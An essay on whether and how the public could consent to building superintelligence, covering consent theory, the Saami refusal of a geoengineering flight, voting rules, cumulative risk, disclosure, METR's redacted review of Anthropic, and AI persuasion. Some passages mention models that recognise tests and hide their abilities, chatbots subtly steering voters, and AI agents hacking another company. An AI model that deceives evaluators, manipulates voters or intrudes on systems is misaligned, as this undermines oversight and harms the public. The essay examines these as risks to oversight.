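Wong thinks people's choice of consent model depends on their politics. Explicit consent suits participatory democracy, in which a decision is legitimate if the people subject to it have deliberated and agreed. Implied consent suits believers in markets, such as the Townhall commentator. In a representative democracy, hypothetical consent to the institutions may be enough. Critics who call AI illegitimate because nobody explicitly consented to it therefore assume a theory of democracy that their opponents may reject.

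This warning is fair, but it doesn't justify letting the companies decide. Wong also discusses a view, which he attributes to Morrow, Kopp and Oppenheimer, that doesn't require anyone's direct consent. They hold that a decision about geoengineering is legitimate if it comes from legitimate political institutions that represent everyone affected and respect their moral rights. A company's board fails that test, and so does the US Congress when the decision affects the rest of the world.

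### The Saami Council's refusal

Geoengineering also provides a real case of a group that said no. In June 2021 researchers at Harvard planned to fly a balloon from Kiruna, in northern Sweden, where the Saami, an indigenous people, live. The flight was part of SCoPEx, a project to study how particles behave in the stratosphere, since spraying them there might cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight. This flight would have tested only the equipment. According to the Keutsch Group, the Harvard team in charge, the balloon would have released no particles, and by some estimates more than 300 stratospheric balloons had flown in 2019.

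Nobody had consulted the Saami. As *Dimming the midnight sun?* (2023) recounts, the Saami Council, which represents them internationally, learned of the plan that February from campaigners against geoengineering. In its *Open letter requesting cancellation of plans for geoengineering related test flights*, the Council warned that the technology could have catastrophic consequences and insisted that such research should wait for full global consensus. The project's advisory committee recommended suspending the flight until it had consulted the Swedish public, including indigenous people. The researchers agreed, and the flight did not take place.

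The Council's vice president, Åsa Larsson-Blind, told The Harvard Crimson that the balloon's first test had limited risks, but she opposed it as "a piece of the puzzle" in developing solar geoengineering. Opponents of superintelligence could say the same about a training run that is harmless in itself. The argument is reasonable if each step makes the next one harder to stop. According to *Dimming the midnight sun?*, indigenous peoples have learned to refuse early because consultation often means hearing about a decision that someone has already made. But the argument needs a limit, or it would forbid almost any research that might lead to something dangerous.

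The refusal helped stop one flight, but it's less clear that it ended SCoPEx. The researchers suspended work by August 2023, and the project formally ended in March 2024. Scientific American quotes its leader, Frank Keutsch, as saying he felt it was time to pursue other research. Shaw and Stock announced the end in *An Update on SCoPEx* and said that Harvard's other work on solar geoengineering would continue. The Saami Council welcomed the end of the project and hoped it would set a precedent. But the refusal did not bind anyone else. By July 2026 the UK was funding five small outdoor experiments, according to POST's *Governance of solar radiation modification research*, a briefing for the UK Parliament, and there was still no dedicated, binding international framework for such research.

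The Saami at least had an organisation that could speak for them. In an earlier case, an experimenter added iron to the sea off Haida Gwaii, in western Canada, with the approval of one of the islands' two Haida band councils. *Dimming the midnight sun?* reports that the other council had not approved, and that many Haida people rejected the project. A developer can seek consent from whichever body is willing to give it. With AI, that body could be a government eager for investment, consenting on behalf of its whole population.

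### Whether a refusal can be overridden

Stopping a balloon did little harm. But if a refusal delays a cure, people may die, and they also have a claim to be heard. The philosopher Jukka Varelius defends collective informed consent by giving up the idea that it always involves a veto. He thinks a veto is sometimes appropriate in a group, but that otherwise a person's power over a decision should match her stake in it. For example, a landowner shouldn't be able to forbid the use of land that means nothing to her if other people need it to survive.

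People on both sides of a decision about existential risk from AI can have their lives at stake. A healthy woman could lose her life if a company builds superintelligence, and a dying man could lose his if nobody does. They can't both have a veto. If each person's say should match their stake in the decision, both of them should get a large say, and so should nearly everyone else, which would look a lot like an ordinary vote.

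Some people may have a weaker claim to refuse because they helped cause the problem. Pacaol and Tumulak (2026) argue in *Earned Consent* that others can override a refusal of solar geoengineering when the people refusing are the main contributors to the emissions behind the climate crisis. This argument would not justify overriding the Saami's refusal, because they are not major polluters.

Applied to AI, this reasoning mostly supports restrictions. Frontier companies and the countries that host them contribute most to the danger, so they would have little standing to veto a measure that reduces it. A farmer in Malawi has contributed nothing, so her refusal to bear the risk would still count. A company might answer that superintelligence is the remedy for another crisis, such as climate change, and that the rich countries that caused that crisis can't refuse the remedy. But superintelligence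 would also endanger everyone who didn't cause the crisis.

Treating a whole country as the culprit is a problem because many Americans have had no more influence over AI companies than the farmer has, and some have campaigned against them. *Earned Consent* is also an argument about who may be overruled. Letting any state that feels threatened do the overruling would be dangerous, and someone still has to decide who the main contributors are.

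Poorer countries might also want a risky technology more than rich ones do. The Breakthrough Institute's *Geoengineering Justice* describes a hypothetical coalition of developing countries that starts geoengineering if the rich world breaks its promises and a majority of the participating states approve. It calls the idea fanciful, but uses it to question whether humanity shares a common fate. Everyone would share in extinction, but perhaps not in the benefits of AI. A country that expects few of those benefits has less reason to accept the risk.

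### Citizens, everyone alive or future people

The easiest people to ask are the citizens of the country where the developers work, because they already have elections and courts. But they are a tiny share of the people at risk of extinction. About 245 million Americans were eligible to vote in 2024, roughly 3% of the world's 8.2 billion people. About 155 million of them voted, or 2% of the world's population, and the winning presidential candidate received some 77 million votes, less than 1%.

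Many democrats would give these other people a say too, appealing to the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) traces the idea to Roman law and illustrates it with a novel in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. Even if every American supported him, people in countries where this made storms worse would have reason to object. The political scientist Robert Dahl thought the principle was probably the best available, but he saw that it could give foreigners a vote. A Latin American friend had told him, half seriously, that his people should vote in US elections.

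The principle's main difficulty is that who is affected depends on what people decide, so officials would need to know the result of a vote before they could determine who was entitled to take part. In a vote on whether to build a system that could kill everyone, a fisherman in Chile apparently has no claim to vote if the proposal is rejected, because his life goes on much as before, but he should have had a vote if it is approved, because the system might kill him.

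The philosopher Robert Goodin avoids the circle by including everyone whom the decision could possibly affect. In practice, as Fung and Gray describe his proposal, everyone in the world would have a vote, through representatives, on every such decision. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* agrees that this is the only coherent reading, but objects that the principle then can't draw boundaries between electorates, which was its original purpose. That is a serious problem for a vote on school buildings or fishing quotas, but much less serious for existential risk, where the correct electorate is everyone.

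Most decisions about AI don't affect everyone, though. *The Right to AI* (2025) applies the all-affected principle to systems that influence loans, university admissions and the political content people see, and concludes that citizens must be able to deliberate on the systems' data and objectives. People in Peru don't need a vote on how a Danish bank uses such software. Somebody has to decide which AI projects are dangerous enough to require a global electorate, and the all-affected principle provides no way to choose who that should be.

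A referendum on who should have a vote would only raise the same question again, as *Democracy for the 21th century* (2015) points out, because somebody must first decide who can vote in that referendum. The philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, suggests letting a small group, perhaps chosen by 15 people drawn at random, find the morally right answer. This would settle the question, but a government that disliked the answer would have no obvious reason to obey it.

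Some theorists prefer to give a say only to people who are subject to a government's commands. That rule explains why Americans, and not Chileans, vote on American taxes. It fits existential risk badly, since a company can kill people without giving them an order. Foreigners could still have influence without a vote. Fung and Gray mention the right to speak at the United Nations and a duty on decision-makers to review how their decisions affect others. Both are weak, but an American agency could start doing such reviews before any world parliament exists.

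If having a stake in a decision entitles people to vote on it, those with larger stakes might be entitled to more voting weight. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby discuss a criterion that weights each person's vote by how much the decision affects her interests. Tännsjö suggests measuring a person's stake as the difference in value to her between the possible outcomes. If extinction would deprive a child of 70 years of life and her grandfather of 10, her vote would count seven times as much as his on that measure. Actual electoral systems give her no vote, although more than two billion children are alive today.

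Angell and Huseby also examine a proposal by Goodin and Tanasoca that gives everyone the same total voting power to divide among decisions as they like. Someone who feared AI more than anything else could put most of her votes into decisions about it, and no official would have to measure her stake. But people who had never heard of the risk would use their votes on other decisions.

Future generations are even harder to include. Some writers want to reserve seats in parliament for their representatives, but Tännsjö replies that people who don't exist yet can't hold a representative to account. He also argues that major political decisions don't affect distant generations in the ordinary sense. A large decision changes who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few centuries it has changed who exists. Those people can't say that the decision made their lives worse, because without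 it they would not have been born. If a decision leads to human extinction, there will be no future people to object to it.

This doesn't make extinction acceptable. Tännsjö thinks an action can be wrong even if it wrongs nobody in particular, for example because it prevents a great deal of happiness. His argument is a fairly convincing case against giving future people votes, and it suggests that their interests should count in some other way. *Defining the demos* (2012) argues that only agents can have a vote, and that focusing on agency shifts the question from who decides to what anyone may permissibly do. On that view, future people could count as a reason to limit what today's voters may choose, and even if everyone alive agreed, they might have no right to risk humanity's future.

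### What each rule does to a person who refuses

An electorate needs a decision rule, and the same rule treats someone who refuses to bear the risk very differently from someone who wants AI built.

| Rule for allowing superintelligence | A person who refuses the risk | A person who wants it built |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone must agree | Can stop it alone | Loses if one other person refuses |
| Simple majority | Bears the risk if just over half accept it | Loses if half the voters refuse |
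| Two-thirds majority | Bears the risk only if two-thirds accept it | Can lose with 60% on her side |
| Agreement of states | Depends on her government, and perhaps on other governments | Depends on governments in the same way |
| Protected right against the risk | Keeps her protection whatever the vote | Loses unless the right has an exception |

One advantage of simple majority rule here is that a majority voting for superintelligence endangers itself too, whereas a majority voting for a dangerous factory can put it in somebody else's neighbourhood. Another argument for it is that majorities tend to be right. Tännsjö describes Condorcet's jury theorem, by which a larger group is more likely to reach the right answer if its voters are right more often than not. With 1,001 independent voters who are each right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 99.9% of the time.

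The theorem also implies that when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, the majority is even more likely to be wrong. If each voter is right only 45% of the time, the majority is right less than 0.1% of the time. The theorem applies only to questions with a correct answer. Whether a system will escape control is such a question, but how much risk to accept for a cure depends at least partly on what people value.

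Majority rule is easier to accept when the losers can win next time. People who lose a vote on superintelligence and turn out to be right about the danger won't get another vote. This is a good reason to require a supermajority, such as two-thirds, before anyone builds it. Even then, up to 2.7 billion of eight billion people could refuse and still bear the risk. The dying man can object that a supermajority lets a minority deny him a cure, and that he won't get another vote either. But his death, though terrible, would leave other people alive to change the rule.

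Requiring states to agree would be easier to organise, because states already negotiate treaties, but giving each state one vote would represent people unequally. The 97 least populous members of the United Nations form a majority of its 193 states but hold less than 5% of the world's population. China and India together hold about 35% and could lose a vote by 191 to 2. A state can usually avoid being bound by a treaty by refusing to sign it, but citizens are usually bound by what their government signs even if they disagree. Unelected governments would also be agreeing on behalf of people who had no way to refuse.

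Weighting votes by power creates a different problem, since one country can hold a majority. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a tentative proposal for a joint project led by nine democracies, would give the United States 52% of the votes. Most decisions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, including when to deploy a system, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. Four of the nine founders could therefore block deployment, but the other members together couldn't approve anything without American support.

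The founding countries have about 9% of the world's people. Forethought admits that the arrangement is unjust to most of humanity and defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to stop one country from deciding everything. That may be true, and several governments would be a better check than none. But the project exists to build AGI and eventually superintelligence, so its members would agree to go ahead before voting on how to proceed. Hansson's complaint about ready-made proposals applies to this treaty too.

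Protected rights take some choices away from voters. They work well in a case like Masley's mosque, which endangers nobody. A right against any risk of extinction would work less well, because it would again give every person a veto over the project. A more workable right would let a majority accept only risks below a low threshold. Courts would then have to estimate a probability on which experts disagree by a factor of ten or more.

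People who lose out from a restriction need rights too. If a government bans a researcher's work, the researcher can reasonably ask for a hearing, an appeal and perhaps compensation. A patient can ask for access to safer medical AI that the ban has no reason to cover. The government can grant all of this without lifting the ban. But if someone refuses to accept a risk of extinction, the government can respect that refusal only by not taking the risk.

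## What people must be asked and told

Before people can vote, they need a question to answer. In surgery the question is usually clear, because the patient comes with a problem and the consent form names an operation. Asveld (2006), in *Informed consent in fields of medical and technological practice*, points out that doctors can also skip the purpose of the treatment, because nearly everyone wants to be healthy. But people often disagree about what a technology is for. She quotes a pamphlet by campaigners who thought the existing phone masts were quite sufficient and called the new 3G masts "nothing but games-antennas for addicted consumers". An official who asked those campaigners only about health risks would have missed much of their objection.

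Asveld concludes that consent to a technology has to cover its aims and whether anyone needs it. If a government sought consent to superintelligence by asking only about extinction, it would miss the objections of people who think the technology would be perfectly safe but still don't want to live alongside it.

### Four questions and what a yes would permit

"Should superintelligence be built?" is the most natural question. A majority that answered yes would authorise building it, but would not settle who should build it, when, or how safely. One voter might picture an international project in 2050, and another might picture Anthropic next spring. A no is clearer, but officials would still have to decide how close to superintelligence a company may get and how long the prohibition lasts.

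When people are asked what probability of catastrophe is acceptable, their answer sets a limit. If they accept 1%, they permit any project below 1%, including ones whose purpose they dislike. They also give a great deal of power to whoever estimates the risk, who can in effect approve a project by estimating 0.5% or stop it by estimating 5%.

Asking people who should decide when to proceed lets them delegate the decision. They might choose a national parliament, an international agency or a panel of scientists, and that body could respond to new evidence without holding another referendum. Democracies handle most technical risks this way. But voters who approve the body have not approved any particular training run, and the arrangement could go badly wrong if frontier companies choose the panel's members.

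Before limiting AI, a government should ask people which restrictions they would accept. Whoever drafts the question would need to name the restrictions, such as a licence for large training runs, a one-year delay or the loss of a model that people already use, and say what people would give up under each. People who accept a restriction authorise the government to impose it. People who reject every restriction may simply distrust the government. They have not agreed to bear a risk of extinction, though a company might be tempted to read their answers that way.

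These four questions differ in substance, not only in wording, though pollsters know that small changes in wording can also change answers. A person could consistently say that superintelligence should exist one day, that no risk above one in a million is acceptable, that an international agency should decide, and that her own government should ban superintelligence for now.

A usable question would therefore have to be more specific: "May this company train this model before this date, if this agency finds that the whole project, including later versions, has less than this chance of causing human extinction?" The wording is awkward, but each "this" stands for something the company would otherwise decide for itself.

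### The Faust parameter, and how risks accumulate

The answer to the probability question is a person's Faust parameter. Aaronson set his at 2%, meaning that he would not consider a lower chance of extinction from continued AI development a good enough reason to halt it. Häggström reports that Aaronson accepts this gamble because many other things threaten humanity and he hopes AI will save us from them. Häggström declines to give a number for his own parameter, but he puts it far below the present risk, which he judges to be well into double-digit percentages.

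Aaronson's 2% figure for acceptable risk covers AI development as a whole. Häggström warns against applying it to each new model, because any reason to accept a 2% risk for GPT-5 would also apply to GPT-6 and to every new version of Claude and Gemini. If each release independently carries a 2% risk, the chance of surviving n releases is 0.98ⁿ.

| Releases | Chance that humanity survives them all |
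|---|---|
| 1 | 98% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 67% |
| 34 | 50.3% |
| 35 | 49.3% |
| 100 | 13% |

If each release of an AI model carried a 2% risk of human extinction, extinction would become more likely than survival at the 35th release. Four companies that each released a model every two months would reach that point in about a year and a half. So people who consent to one release have not consented to a series, even if every release is as risky as the one they approved.

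The risks from each release might not be independent. Suppose the only danger is a 2% chance that the usual method of controlling AI fails above human level, and that any failure would show up in the first superhuman model. Then either that model kills everyone or the later ones are safe, and the total risk stays at 2%. But each model is usually more capable than the last, so the risk per release could rise. The table shows the total risk people would permit if they approved a separate 2% for every release, and is not a forecast.

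The obvious fix is to ask for a limit on the total risk, but such a limit would be hard to apply. To keep the risk from 35 releases below 2%, each could carry only about 0.06%, or one chance in 1,700. Experts disagree about the overall risk by a factor of ten or more, so they can't certify that a model's risk is that low. Someone would also have to divide the allowed risk among companies, because a single reckless release could use up all of it. Counting releases would also miss powerful models that a company uses only internally. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a note in January 2025 titled "AI models can be dangerous before public deployment".

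Turning people's answers into a limit on risk also requires a decision rule, and the limit depends on which rule is chosen. For example, nine voters might have Faust parameters of 0, 0, 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 10%. Five of them would accept a risk of 1%, so a simple majority would permit it. A two-thirds majority needs six votes and would permit only 0.1%, a tenth as much. Under a unanimity rule, the two voters at zero would forbid any risk.

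### What a reasonable person would want to know

In 2015 the UK Supreme Court ruled on how much a doctor must tell a patient. Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, had faced a 9 to 10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Her doctor did not mention this, partly because the doctor believed that women who heard about the risk would ask for a caesarean. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he was born with severe disabilities. The court held that doctors must disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant. Under that test, a doctor who expects a patient to refuse the recommended care if she learns of a risk has a strong reason to tell her about it.

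Nobody could seriously argue that a reasonable person would attach no significance to a chance of extinction. For superintelligence, the same test suggests at least the following contents for the form:

- what the developers expect people to gain, how soon, and who would get it first
- what could go wrong, including harms short of extinction such as mass unemployment
- the range of expert estimates, with the exact event and period that each one covers
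- why the experts disagree, for example about whether anyone can control a system more intelligent than its makers
- the alternatives, including a delay, and what each would cost in lives and money
- who profits if people say yes
- what nobody knows, and what inspectors have seen but may not reveal

Any risk estimate on the form should come with a definition of the outcome being estimated. According to Semafor's *Trump eyes more AI restrictions following OpenAI's model going rogue*, MIT surveyed 272 experts, who thought that 18 of 24 categories of AI risk each had a more than 10% chance of causing a "catastrophic" outcome before 2030. In the survey, "catastrophic" meant a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage. If the form gave the figure without this definition, it would mislead readers, who could mistake "more than 10%" for the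 chance of extinction.

People also care who is asking. Asveld cites interviews about biobanks, which store blood and DNA for research, in which several people said they would be less willing to donate to a company. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic was preparing in November 2026 for what might be the biggest stock market flotation ever. A reasonable person would want to know about a company's financial interest, even though it doesn't make the company's claims false.

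A government that wants to ban superintelligence must be equally candid with people and tell them that a ban might delay cures, that some patients would die waiting, and that a rival country might keep developing it anyway. People who hear only about extinction from campaigners cannot give informed consent to a ban either.

### Consent when nobody knows the probability

Informed consent may still be possible when nobody knows how likely an AI catastrophe is. In *Informed Consent in Asymmetrical Relationships*, Spruit, van de Poel and Doorn (2016) answer a similar objection about nanomaterials, engineered particles whose effects on health are poorly understood. They reply that medicine has the same problem, since many drugs turn out to have unexpected side effects once they are on sale, and volunteers in clinical trials accept even more uncertainty. They think uncertainty calls for an open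 discussion of possible harms and of the limits of what anyone knows.

This seems right, provided the researchers also say what evidence they have and what would make them stop. But medicine also limits the damage when the evidence turns out to be wrong. In a London trial in 2006, doctors gave a new antibody called TGN1412 to six healthy men within a couple of hours, and all six suffered organ failure. They survived, and an expert inquiry recommended that researchers give a new high-risk drug to one volunteer first and wait before giving it to others. Researchers could not take this precaution with an uncontrollable superintelligence, because they could not confine the risk to one person.

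Better tests might supply the missing probability, but Häggström doubts that present ones can. Testers can try only a finite number of situations, and users kept finding new abilities in GPT-4 for months after its release. A model might also recognise a test and hide what it can do. Häggström calls the problem largely circular, because to trust the result, testers would already need to know that the model isn't deceiving them, which is part of what they are trying to find out. The objection is weaker when a test catches a model doing something dangerous, since that result is still informative.

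Experts put the risk anywhere from below 1% to above 25%, so the drafters can ask each person whether she would agree if the lowest serious estimate were right, and then whether she would agree if the highest were. Someone who says yes both times has consented despite the uncertainty, and someone who says no both times has refused. Someone who agrees only at the lowest estimate has given conditional consent, and a company that treats her answer as a yes has settled the scientific dispute in its own favour without saying so. Averaging the estimates would hide how many people gave this conditional answer.

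### What companies publish, and what Anthropic redacted

Frontier companies publish a good deal about their models, including test results and risk reports. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) finds this inadequate because no company's public claims cover all the important questions about loss of control, and the claims companies do make are too imprecise for anyone to confirm or refute. Companies have described the benefits of AI at length but have disclosed only some of the unknowns.

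METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of automating AI research and did not think it adequately supported its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample, and METR thought the results were little evidence about the overall risk. The conclusion may still have been true, but a reader of the published report had no good way to tell.

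In a later, much deeper investigation, between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR's staff examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for consent because if each model helps to build the next one faster, dangerous abilities could arrive before anyone has had time to test them or hold a vote. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the investigators estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times. They attribute most of the acceleration to AI. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* gives their best guess as about 80%.

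Anthropic let METR see scores for unreleased models, internal surveys and data on computing power, and METR conducted about 15 interviews with key staff. METR then submitted a report of roughly 100 pages, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted material.

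Anthropic gave a safety reason for the redactions, telling METR that it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could give rivals "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that METR was worried about.

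Someone who fears a race to superintelligence should take the second reason for secrecy seriously. Drug companies also keep their manufacturing methods secret, and patients can still give informed consent because they need to know a drug's side effects, not how it is made. With AI, however, the methods are part of the evidence about the dangers. To judge how soon Anthropic's models might become dangerous, a scientist would want to know what is making them improve, which the company can't safely publish. The commercial reason is much weaker, because a company that exposes other people to a risk of death can hardly ask them to stay uninformed for the sake of its profits. Outsiders also can't tell which of the two reasons lies behind any particular redaction.

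The episode also shows why a company's own summary is a poor substitute. Anthropic had set itself a warning threshold, which Rodriguez describes as the point where AI lets the company make two years of progress in one. It planned to have stronger security and monitoring by then. In August 2026 it said it did not believe its models had reached that point. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. KSL reports that METR also concluded that the public version of Anthropic's report understated the acceleration.

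### Whether a trusted inspector can stand in for the public

Most voters could not interpret the redacted evidence even if Anthropic published it. They can't interpret the raw data from a vaccine trial either, and they rely on a regulator who can. Perhaps METR could similarly read the redacted evidence and tell the public what matters. METR has suggested that developers could share sensitive information with governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries, according to a summary in PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*.

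Cotra, who works at METR, is wary of this and wants evaluators to publish enough evidence for outside scientists to form their own views. One of her reasons is that if evaluators publish only a verdict, nobody outside can tell whether they were careful or just friendly to the company. She also notes that outside scientists could be harmed by a catastrophe but would gain less than company staff from going faster. METR's assessment, published six weeks after her article, did not meet her standard, as METR acknowledged. It wrote that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

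An inspector can easily check a plain fact on the public's behalf, such as whether a company keeps its models behind a locked door. Inspectors are a worse substitute for the public when the evidence is ambiguous, because equally honest inspectors might interpret it differently and voters would hear only one interpretation.

An inspector's independence also depends on the terms of its work. METR lives on donations and takes no payment from the companies for its evaluations, though they give it access to their models and credits for using them. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but without a right to publish, their independence rested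 partly on the company's restraint. Secrecy is not always this extensive. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and apart from exceptions noted in the text, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

Another difference is that a drug regulator can keep a drug off the market, while METR can only tell people what it thinks. thezvi suggests, following the journalist Kelsey Piper, that Congress should subpoena Anthropic and read the full report. Elected representatives would then see the evidence without giving it to competitors, as long as nobody leaked it. A government could go further and appoint several inspectors with different views of the danger, including someone who thinks it is exaggerated. If they all read the same secret pages and agreed, voters would have a good reason to believe them. Until something like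 this exists, the form should tell people plainly that saying yes partly means trusting METR.

### Checking that people have understood

Medical researchers check that volunteers have understood a consent form, even if they have signed it. In the teach-back method, a nurse asks the volunteer to explain the study in their own words, corrects any mistakes and asks again. Other researchers give a short quiz, asking, for example, whether volunteers may leave at any time, and go back over any wrong answers. In 2004 James Flory and Ezekiel Emanuel reviewed trials of ways to improve volunteers' understanding in *Interventions to Improve Research Participants' Understanding in Informed Consent for Research*. Videos and improved forms had limited success, and longer one-to-one conversations seemed to work best.

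Talking individually with a whole electorate is more feasible than one might expect. Fifteen minutes with each of the 245 million Americans eligible to vote would take about 61 million hours, or a year's full-time work for some 34,000 people. The US Census Bureau hires far more people than that to count the population. Reaching everyone on Earth would be much harder.

A quiz for a vote on superintelligence should have answers that optimists and pessimists both accept. Five questions might be:

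1. Do experts mostly agree that the risk of extinction is tiny, mostly agree that it is large, or disagree widely? (They disagree widely.)
2. If the system escapes human control, can you avoid the danger by not using it? (No.)
3. If 35 releases each carry a separate 2% risk of extinction, is the total risk about 2%, 20% or 50%? (About 50%.)
4. What might people lose if the government bans superintelligence? (Any real cost will do, such as a delayed cure.)
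5. In your own words, what will happen next if most people vote no? (The answer should match the proposal on the ballot.)

A clinical trial can turn away a volunteer who keeps failing the comprehension quiz, but a democracy should not exclude voters this way. Officials in the American South used literacy tests for decades to stop Black citizens from voting. People who fail a quiz about AI would also bear the same risk as those who pass. It would be better to use the quiz to test the government's information campaign. The government could quiz 2,000 randomly chosen people, with a margin of error of about two percentage points, and postpone the vote if too few understood the information. Most people know so little about AI risk now that the first attempt would probably fail. Companies would gain from public confusion if they could keep building AI during the delay, so the government would need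 to suspend the riskiest work until the vote.

### Persuasion by AI, and whether people can say no

A well-informed person can still fail to choose freely. Spruit and colleagues warn that a doctor can steer a patient by how she presents the facts. They also cite research on women who agreed to gynaecological procedures they did not really want, because of what they thought others expected of women. In a vote on AI, the AI products themselves could steer voters.

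Experiments suggest that AI would be fairly good at persuading voters. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues had people talk to a chatbot that argued for a candidate in a national election. In the United States, a chatbot promoting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved around ten points. The researchers also found large effects on views of a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics. That measure is a closer parallel to a vote on superintelligence, since most voters have no settled loyalty on either subject.

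In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain to find out what makes a chatbot persuasive. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue made them up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring the message to the individual had much less effect. The chatbots were most persuasive when they filled their replies with factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

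If a chatbot gives someone true and relevant information and she changes her mind, she is no less free, and her consent is better than before. The danger is a stream of plausible claims, some false, that arrive faster than she can check them. The experiments also used paid volunteers who sat through a political conversation, whereas a voter at home can end the conversation. Campaigners on both sides could use chatbots, so the effects might partly cancel out.

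Opposing campaigns would not cancel out if one side controlled the chatbots that people already use. Frontier AI companies have a huge stake in the result, and hundreds of millions of people ask their products for advice every week. Without lying, a company could train its model to be a little warmer about the benefits of AI, and outsiders would struggle to notice. Before any vote on AI policy, inspectors should be able to examine the instructions and training that shape a model's answers on the subject, and companies should have to publish how their models respond to the ballot questions. Anti-AI campaigns that use chatbots should face the same rules.

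Spruit and colleagues add that consent must be voluntary. Inspecting chatbots and reflecting carefully can't make it voluntary if people have no alternative. If voters believe that superintelligence will arrive whatever they answer, many will say yes only to have some influence over it. To make the choice voluntary, a government would have to show people, before they vote, how it would enforce a no vote.

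## How weak public understanding undermines decisions about AI risk

People already answer polls about AI and elect the politicians who regulate it, based on whatever they know about it. It is hard to tell how much they know, because most pollsters ask people how well informed they feel and only a few test their knowledge.

### What people think they know

Americans feel fairly well informed about AI. The share of adults who had heard a lot about it rose from 26% in 2022 to 48% in February 2026 (Pew Research Center, 2026). In a March poll, 14% of adults felt they knew a great deal about AI, 31% a good amount, and only 19% hardly anything (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026).

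These answers measure confidence, which is easily mistaken for knowledge. The Future of Life Institute (2025) reported from its October 2025 survey that "the majority of Americans have a basic or working knowledge of AI", but the question only asked people to rate their own knowledge and did not test it.

### What they know when somebody tests them

The Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 American adults about AI in August 2025. *How do people think AI works?* (2026) analyses the data. Most respondents (86%) knew that chatbots write text and answer questions. But when asked what the AI is doing when it responds, only 28% chose the right answer, that it is "guessing what words should come next based on patterns it learned". Another 45% thought it looks up the exact answer in a database, 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a human in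 the background writes each answer.

With four options, people guessing at random would have been right 25% of the time. The margin of error was 3.2 points, so the public as a whole did hardly better than chance. Regular users of AI did no better than anyone else, at 27%. On another question, 39% knew that AI learns to write by reading huge amounts of text, while 33% thought that programmers wrote down rules for it. Graduates and frequent users did better on this second question.

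The database answer is understandable. Users of Microsoft's Copilot interviewed for *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) mostly pictured it as a search engine, and Copilot does draw on a Bing search when it composes an answer. The multiple-choice format may also have led people to choose that answer. In *AI Misconception and Adoption Among Indonesian K-12 Teachers* (2026), 132 teachers explained in their own words what ChatGPT does with an instruction, and only 21.5% described it as retrieving information. That sample is small and mostly from one province, so the comparison with Americans is loose.

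People know more about what chatbots get wrong than about how they work. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025, and 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) asked 2,519 adults in October 2025 whether an AI's answer might be wrong even when it sounds definitive, and 74% agreed. In the Searchlight survey, only 51% knew that an AI "hallucinates" when it makes things up. The wording probably explains much of the difference, since agreeing that a machine may be wrong is easier than defining jargon. For a decision about risk, knowing that AI can be wrong matters more than knowing the term.

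Eom and colleagues also asked whether generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do", a question closer to the danger of losing control. About 42% of respondents at least somewhat agreed, and 33% disagreed. The statement is ambiguous, because a chatbot does usually wait for a prompt. But someone who believes that AI systems cannot act against instructions will find it hard to take seriously the idea of an AI that resists its makers. The survey came before the summer of 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI hacked into another company, so some people may have changed their minds.

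### What nobody has measured

No published survey appears to test whether people know what "superintelligence" means or know that heads of AI companies have publicly warned of extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study of an audience at Harvard, notes that little work has examined how people with different levels of background knowledge assess the risk.

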